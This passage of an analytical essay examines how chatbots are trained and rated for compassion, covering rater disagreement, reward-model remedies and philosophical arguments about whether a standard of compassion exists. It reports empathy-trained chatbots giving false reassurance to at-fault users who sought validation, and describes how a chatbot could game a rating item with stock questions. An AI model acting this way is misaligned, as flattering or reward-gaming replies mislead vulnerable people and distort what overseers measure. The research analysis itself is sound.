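The training raised the rate of false reassurance for at-fault posters by 11 points even when they asked for honesty, compared with 13 points when they made no such request. The wishes of a minority of simulated users therefore changed the answers for everyone. In the worked example, the majority's taste overrode the minority's, but the cause is the same because in both cases one score has to serve people whom the system cannot tell apart.

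The empathy benchmark EQ-Bench3 would not have detected the change, because the trained chatbots' scores on it were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. Zhang and colleagues also tested empathy-trained chatbots that other teams had released. Five of the six usable ones sided more often than their original models with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those chatbots also differ from their originals in other ways, so only the controlled experiment shows causation. That experiment used one main model and one simulator, so it is unknown how strongly real users would produce the same shift.

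### What the remedies assume and cost

Developers could respond to disagreement in at least five ways.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only the sub-components that raters agree on | Raters agree about what matters | Little, since fewer ratings settle each question |
| Use LLM judges that experts have checked | Experts have the right standard | Expert time, again whenever the chatbot changes |
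| Predict the distribution of ratings | The spread reflects real differences | Ratings kept separate, and more of them |
| Choose whose ratings count | The developer can defend the choice | Recruiting people who are hard to reach |
| Adapt to the individual user | The system can tell what the user needs | Personal data, or an extra question |

Training a model only on the sub-components that raters score reliably would leave out the less reliable questions about understanding, which many patients may care about most. The reliable sub-components, such as whether a reply encourages someone to say more, are also easy to imitate. A chatbot can satisfy that one by ending every reply with "How does that make you feel?", even when a patient who has asked whether to be scared needs a phone number.

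Low reliability is easier to fix than an item that measures the wrong thing. A developer can make ratings more reliable by averaging more of them, but the number of questions in a reply doesn't measure understanding, however many raters count them. Developers may do better to use the reliable items as a minimum standard, penalizing replies that fail them but giving no extra reward to replies that exceed them.

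LLM judges that have been checked against experts can score far more replies than experts could. Kumar and colleagues want rigorous evaluation before and during deployment, partly because a model's empathic skills might change unexpectedly. Evaluation during deployment is essential if the judge supplies a reward, because experts will have checked the judge on ordinary replies, while training favors whatever replies it overrates. The models in Kumar and colleagues' study were poor at spotting dismissive remarks, so a chatbot trained on their scores could become more dismissive while its reward rose. Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would agree only weakly with recipients.

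The third remedy treats variation in the labels as information. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the reward model predicts a range of values for each reply instead of one. They measure the effect of hidden context with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the replies' average values}}{\text{that variance} + \text{average spread within a reply}}$$

which has the same form as an intraclass correlation. They tested it on comparisons that raters had made for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the model which. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two sets separately and 0.53 for the mixture, so the model had detected a conflict that nobody had labelled.

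Developers can then favor replies whose worst plausible value is still acceptable. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. The cautious version made this error 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

That caution works better for handling harmful instructions than for comforting people. If 70% of patients would rate a warm reply 5 and 30% would rate it 1, a cautious system would instead choose a bland reply that everyone rates 3. The method also treats careless clicks as hidden context, so noise can look like a difference in values. If each person judges a single pair of replies only once, the method cannot distinguish raters who are each undecided from raters who disagree with one another. Recording rater identities and repeating some comparisons would help with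 both problems.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes a related proposal, which changes the penalty so that the chatbot gives each reply as often as raters prefer it. In the biopsy example, the chatbot would send the warm reply 70% of the time. It would still send the reply the minority prefers, but not specifically to the patients who prefer it. If patients are divided as the raters were and the chatbot cannot tell which reply each one prefers, 58% get their preferred reply, compared with 70% if it always sends the warm one.

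Developers already choose whose ratings count when they recruit raters, as the researchers in the blinded comparisons did. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users as they would report the reward, and suggest adding users who give high ratings to replies that challenge them. Recipients have the strongest claim to judge whether a reply comforted them. But some recipients give high ratings to reassurance they should not get, and a developer who excludes them may also exclude people who need comfort and have done nothing wrong. Experts can spot the false reassurance, but they are poor at predicting how recipients will feel.

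A model that adapts to each user would not need one answer for everyone. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) extends PERM's reward with memories of the user's past and preferences. Needs also change within a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that someone may want reassurance first, then understanding, and only later advice, so a fixed set of criteria will be wrong for part of the exchange. *Echo-N1* adds that people's stated preferences can differ from what they need at that moment, which misleads a reward model trained on those preferences.

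Personalisation can also give people more of what harms them. When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot each user's goal during training, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It sided less with at-fault posters who had other goals, so false reassurance became concentrated on the people who wanted it. Users' goals are also hard to guess. Predictions based on a user's opening message had a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where chance is 0.50.

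It is simpler for the chatbot to ask what the user wants. It could tell the patient with the biopsy letter that "atypical" is not a diagnosis of cancer, then ask whether they would like to talk about the wait or plan the call to the clinic. The chatbot should use the answer to choose what to talk about next, but its explanation of the letter should be the same whichever the patient picks.

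## Does disagreement show that there is no standard of machine compassion?

A developer who picks any of these remedies assumes that some replies really are more compassionate than others. A sceptic can reject that assumption and point to the raters' disagreement as the reason. In steps, the argument is:

1. Competent raters disagree about which replies are compassionate.
2. Much of this disagreement would remain if every rater were careful and well informed.
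3. Where it would remain, no single standard is correct.
4. A training target needs a single correct standard.
5. Therefore, compassion cannot be a training target.

The sceptic's conclusion covers only the replies that raters would still dispute. To rule out any standard of compassion, the sceptic must also claim that such disputes affect nearly every comparison a developer would want to make.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

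In 1977 the philosopher John Mackie used a similar argument against objective moral values, based on the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that he did not think this variation was enough by itself, because scientists disagree too. He thought that scientific disagreement comes from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because ways of life differ. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

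Mackie thought moral views reflect a way of life, and the raters' scores may similarly reflect their training. Communication scholars learn to validate feelings before offering advice, so they mark down a reply that starts with advice. Oncologists can check the medical content and may score the tone separately.

According to the encyclopedia, this reasoning has a weakness. People may come to approve of monogamy by living with it whether or not monogamy is right, so explaining their approval this way doesn't settle whether there are moral facts. Similarly, knowing that a scholar's training produced a low score doesn't tell us whether the training was right. The explanation makes the score weaker evidence of how compassionate the response is, but it leaves open whether there is a standard of machine compassion.

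Mackie also argued against a stronger claim than a developer needs. He denied that values exist independently of people, and hardly anyone thinks that the compassion in a chatbot's reply does. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that even Mackie did not think moral values had to be objective to exist. If that reading is right, someone could accept his whole argument and still believe in standards of compassion that people have made.

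### What care and information would remove

Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Those who believe in moral facts usually reply that much disagreement isn't radical, because it comes from false beliefs, self-interest, bias or too little reflection.

Some of the disagreement among raters clearly isn't radical. Some raters, including one of the three communication experts, seem to have read a question differently from the rest. Others may disagree about a fact, such as whether the patient with the biopsy letter has already rung the clinic.

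Self-interest explains less of the disagreement about chatbot empathy than it does of moral disagreement. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) argues that self-interest accounts for a great deal of moral disagreement, and says it would be surprising to find people whose moral views went against their interests. But in the Chinese cancer study, the oncologists rated GPT-4's empathy above that of their own profession.

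The disagreement among the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies to people in distress is better evidence for the sceptic, because their different priorities look like considered clinical views that more information might not change. Premise 2 will remain a prediction until the psychiatrists score the replies again after learning the same facts about each user and reading one another's reasons.

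Enoch doubts that disagreement alone can establish such a premise. If two careful, sober people do the same long calculation and get different answers, we infer that at least one of them made a mistake, because we already believed that the calculation has one right answer. Someone who already believes in moral facts can likewise treat a moral disagreement as evidence of a mistake. Anyone who insists that neither side is mistaken is assuming that there was no fact to get wrong.

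This defence works for some questions about a chatbot's reply. If two raters disagree about whether the practical reply suggests a next step, one of them has misread it. The defence is much less convincing when they disagree about which reply is more compassionate, because few people start out believing that this question has one answer for every frightened patient. Enoch accepts that apparently faultless disagreement carries some weight with someone who has not yet taken a side. He also limits his case to judgments of right and wrong or good and bad, and sets aside "thick" concepts, which describe as well as evaluate. His examples include "kind", and "compassionate" surely belongs with it.

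A developer could try to reduce the disagreement by counting only experts' ratings, but the sceptic will object that choosing the experts already assumes the standard in dispute. For example, experts who were taught to validate feelings first will probably agree that validation comes first. Enoch notes that anyone can guarantee agreement on a method by counting only people who already accept it. His example is physics, where creationists who reject the scientific method don't count as physicists.

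Physics excludes some people's judgments too, and nobody gives up on it for that reason, so excluding people does not by itself show that there is no standard. But physicists can point to successful predictions, which give outsiders a reason to trust them. The communication experts predicted poorly how recipients would feel. If experts could predict this well, there would be a reason to count their judgments that did not depend on their own theory of empathy.

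### Disagreeing about thresholds and about order

Two people can disagree about which replies count as compassionate but agree completely on how to rank them by compassion. In the earlier example, rater B scored every reply one point higher than rater A. With a cut-off of 4, B would call two replies compassionate and A only one, although they ranked all four in the same order. Someone training a chatbot on comparisons needs only the ranking.

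The ratings of relationship advice that Festor and colleagues collected show how far this helps. Raters' general severity affects the threshold but not the order. Without it, the variation in cognitive empathy ratings consists of the text's 21.5% and a remainder of 51.2%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two raters put two randomly chosen texts in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{21.5}{21.5 + 51.2} \approx 0.30$$

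This comes to about 60%, when coin-tossing would give 50%. Removing severity therefore leaves a great deal of disagreement about order.

That figure is an average over easy and hard comparisons. The same assumptions give the following results for texts that are close together or far apart. The "better" text is the one that a very large group of raters would score higher.

| Gap between the texts, in standard deviations | One rater picks the better text | Two raters agree |
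|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 4 | 97% | 94% |

Raters can therefore agree about the extremes and still split almost evenly over the middle. Low overall agreement doesn't show that they would disagree about a cruel reply and a kind one. But fewer than one pair in a hundred in this collection would be four standard deviations apart. Drafts from a single polite chatbot would probably be even closer together, so most of the comparisons used in training would be ones on which raters disagree.

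Some of those close comparisons may have no correct answer. The encyclopedia describes a similar proposal in ethics, that some but not all moral questions are indeterminate. Enoch objects that if a question is indeterminate, people who confidently take either side are mistaken. That is hard to accept in the abortion debate but plausible when two replies are nearly equal. Raters making a forced choice cannot report a tie, so their answers will look like disagreement even if none of them has a firm opinion.

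Neither thresholds nor near-ties can explain the disagreement in the cancer study. Patients and oncologists ranked the doctors and GPT-4 in opposite orders on treatment decisions, and the patients' preference was strong.

### A standard relative to the recipient

Raters may rank replies differently because they imagine different recipients. Suppose one patient with the biopsy letter has already rung the clinic and looked up "atypical", and now lies awake worrying. Another has no idea what the word means or whom to call. Two raters might agree that the warm reply deserves a 5 for the first patient and a 2 for the second, and that the practical reply deserves the reverse. If they aren't told which patient it is and each pictures a different one, they will rank the replies in opposite orders while applying the same standard.

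The encyclopedia describes a similar reply to cases of cultural disagreement. When one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, their judgments do not conflict if each concerns only the society that makes it. More basic shared principles might even explain both judgments, given the societies' different conditions.

A standard can depend on the recipient without being arbitrary. The right strength of reading glasses varies from person to person, and an optician can still get it wrong. Similarly, a rater makes a mistake by giving the practical reply a 5 when the patient has already rung the clinic. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, observes that people will find variation in basic moral principles unacceptable if they think it is part of morality's "job description" to be the same everywhere, but few people would demand that comfort be the same everywhere.

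This kind of relativity differs from the kind in which the answer depends on the rater. Some philosophers hold that the same moral claim can be true by one person's standards and false by another's, so two people can disagree without either being at fault. If compassion worked that way, an oncologist and a fellow patient could disagree about the same message to the same patient and both be right, even after learning everything about that patient. The developer would then have to choose between their judgments, and no fact about the patient would help.

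Researchers could test which kind of relativity is involved by showing one group of raters only the message and another group the message with a description of the person who wrote it. If the group with the description agreed much more, much of the original disagreement was about the recipient. The remaining disagreement would be stronger evidence for the sceptic than the total disagreement is.

Raters who know the recipient can still disagree about whether a reply is compassionate. For example, a person who has behaved badly may want to hear that they did nothing wrong. One rater may judge that reply by what the person wants, while another considers what would do them good. Compassion includes the wish to relieve suffering, which gives some support to the second rater, but the reply that brings relief now may differ from the one that brings relief later.

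### Compassion as an essentially contested concept

Raters agree more when researchers ask narrower questions, such as whether a reply encourages the person to say more. A sceptic can answer that this does not show that raters agree about compassion. Two raters may agree that a warm reply invites a patient to talk and that a practical one gives her something to do, but still disagree about which is more compassionate.

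The philosopher Richard Hare's thought experiment about the word "good" supports the sceptic. As the encyclopedia describes it, Hare imagined groups of people who all use the word to commend but apply it to different things and by different criteria. He thought they would still genuinely disagree. Raters who use "compassionate" as praise may likewise disagree about what deserves praise, and answering narrower questions for them will not settle that disagreement.

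*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives a reason to expect such disputes to continue. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, while others emphasize direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. They give real arguments and sometimes win people over, but no argument can settle the dispute. Gallie thought people dispute the concepts of art, democracy and the Christian tradition in the same way.

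Such a concept has to meet five conditions, and compassion seems to meet the first four easily:

- It credits someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, which for compassion include noticing suffering, understanding it, caring about it and acting on it.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement in ways nobody could predict, and machines that write consoling messages are such a circumstance.

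Gallie's fifth condition is that each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria. Perry and Inzlicht, who disagree about how much it matters that an author cares, clearly meet it. Crowdworkers who choose a number from 1 to 5 may never have come across a rival view. Their disagreement may come more from an unclear question than from an endless dispute, and clearer wording could reduce it.

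Gallie also considered the objection that the supporters are confusing several achievements, such as fast bowling and straight bowling. He answered that the teams compete for one championship if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, a team or tradition whose play everyone admires but whose strengths they weigh differently. The biblical Good Samaritan could be an exemplar for compassion. He felt pity for a wounded stranger, bandaged him, took him to an inn and paid the bill. A reader who most admires the pity will doubt that a chatbot can follow his example, while one who most admires the practical help will doubt this less.

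If compassion is contested in this way, collecting more ratings will only show which side has more supporters. In Gallie's game, everyone may recognise one team as "the effective champions" because it has the largest and loudest following, without agreeing that it plays best. Similarly, a reward model fitted to majority preferences identifies the reply that most raters prefer, but supporters of other replies have no reason to accept that it is the most compassionate.

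Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds Gallie's original thesis obscure enough to have produced conflicting interpretations, so calling compassion essentially contested does not settle much by itself. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to medical education, where committees argue about "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree, though medical schools still assess students for both.

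They can do so partly because people who weigh the parts of an achievement differently will still agree about many cases. Suppose a reply gets one score for acknowledging fear and another for practical help, and a rater puts weight $w$ on the first and $1 - w$ on the second:

$$S = w\,a + (1 - w)\,h$$

If the warm reply scores 5 for acknowledgment and 2 for help, and the practical reply scores 2 and 5, the warm reply ranks higher when $w$ is above one half and lower when it is below. But a curt reply that scores 1 on both ranks below the other two whatever the weight. More generally, every rater who gives each part some weight will prefer a reply that is better in every part.

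How often one reply beats another on every part of empathy depends on how many parts there are and how they are related. If three parts varied independently, one reply would beat the other on all three in a quarter of comparisons. With six independent parts, the share would fall to about 3%. Real scores for the parts tend to rise and fall together, which makes the share larger.

### Noisy marks and training targets

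Teachers mark essays under similar conditions. Two examiners may give the same history essay 58 and 66, and may disagree about which of two good essays is better. Students have reason to complain about this, but few conclude that no essay is better than another. Universities appoint second markers, discuss borderline cases, and treat small differences in marks with caution.

If the sceptic holds that a training target needs a single correct standard because every useful assessment does, the same argument would rule out marking essays, where examiners also disagree. An argument that leads to a false conclusion in one field is hard to trust in another, an objection philosophers call overgeneralisation. The sceptic's argument may even undermine itself. Careful and well-informed philosophers disagree about what disagreement shows, so if lasting disagreement always meant that no standard was correct,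 there would be no correct standard for judging the argument.

The sceptic can avoid both problems by pointing to one of the relevant differences between marking exams and judging compassion. An examination board publishes its criteria and has the authority to set them, so a student who dislikes the criteria can at least learn what they are. No board has that authority over compassion. A developer who writes a scoring guide can decide how a chatbot behaves, but that gives the developer no special claim to decide what compassion is. Since training can turn a small shared preference into nearly uniform behaviour, an error in the developer's guide may also matter more than an error in an examiner's.

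Better agreement among raters would not show that a standard exists either. History examiners who all rewarded neat handwriting would give similar marks, but those marks would not measure knowledge of history. Researchers need other evidence that a score measures compassion. For example, they could rewrite replies to remove the concern while keeping the length and politeness, and check whether the scores fall.

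Recipients' relief is useful evidence too, but it isn't the same as compassion. A clumsy friend may care a great deal and say so without calming the patient, while a brisk recorded message with her test result might relieve her completely.

These objections show that choosing a target for compassion takes more justification than choosing one for essays, but not that the target has to rank every reply. A developer could reward the chatbot only where one reply is better on any reasonable weighting, and leave the choice among good replies to the person who asked. Premise 4 is therefore too strong, though the sceptic can fairly say that a chatbot trained this way would learn only the undisputed part of compassion.

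### Three different conclusions

People who say there is "no standard" of compassion may mean that there is no fact about which replies are compassionate, that no single ranking applies to everyone, or that current measures are poor. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

The claim that there is no fact about whether a reply is compassionate has the least support. A reply that mocked a patient for being frightened would not be compassionate on any definition that researchers use, because it expresses no concern for her suffering. A sceptic may say that we agree about this case only because we share an upbringing. Singh, writing about disagreement among moral philosophers, argues that neither agreement nor disagreement is evidence against moral facts. The verdict on the mocking reply, however, follows from the meaning of "compassion" and does not depend on how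 many people agree with it.

The evidence that there is no single ranking for everyone is much stronger. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, whether the AI earned clearly higher empathy ratings than a human depended on whether people had asked for the AI or the human. Better measurement might make this result clearer. If researchers asked each patient twice which reply they would rather have received, and each patient gave the same answer both times but patients disagreed with one another, the measure would be excellent and there would still be no common ranking.

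Some current measures are poor. Most studies comparing chatbots with clinicians used untested questions, and a single lay rating is weak evidence of how compassionate a particular reply is. These flaws could exist even if one ranking of replies were right for everyone, just as a bad thermometer gives unreliable readings of a definite temperature.

Even if there is a standard of compassion, a developer can still be no better off than if there were none when no available rating can detect it, because the chatbot learns only from the ratings. Enoch makes a similar point about moral facts, saying that ones nobody could ever discover would be "a very small comfort" to those who believe in them. Unlike someone faced with undiscoverable facts, though, the developer can try to improve the ratings, for instance by telling raters more about the recipient.
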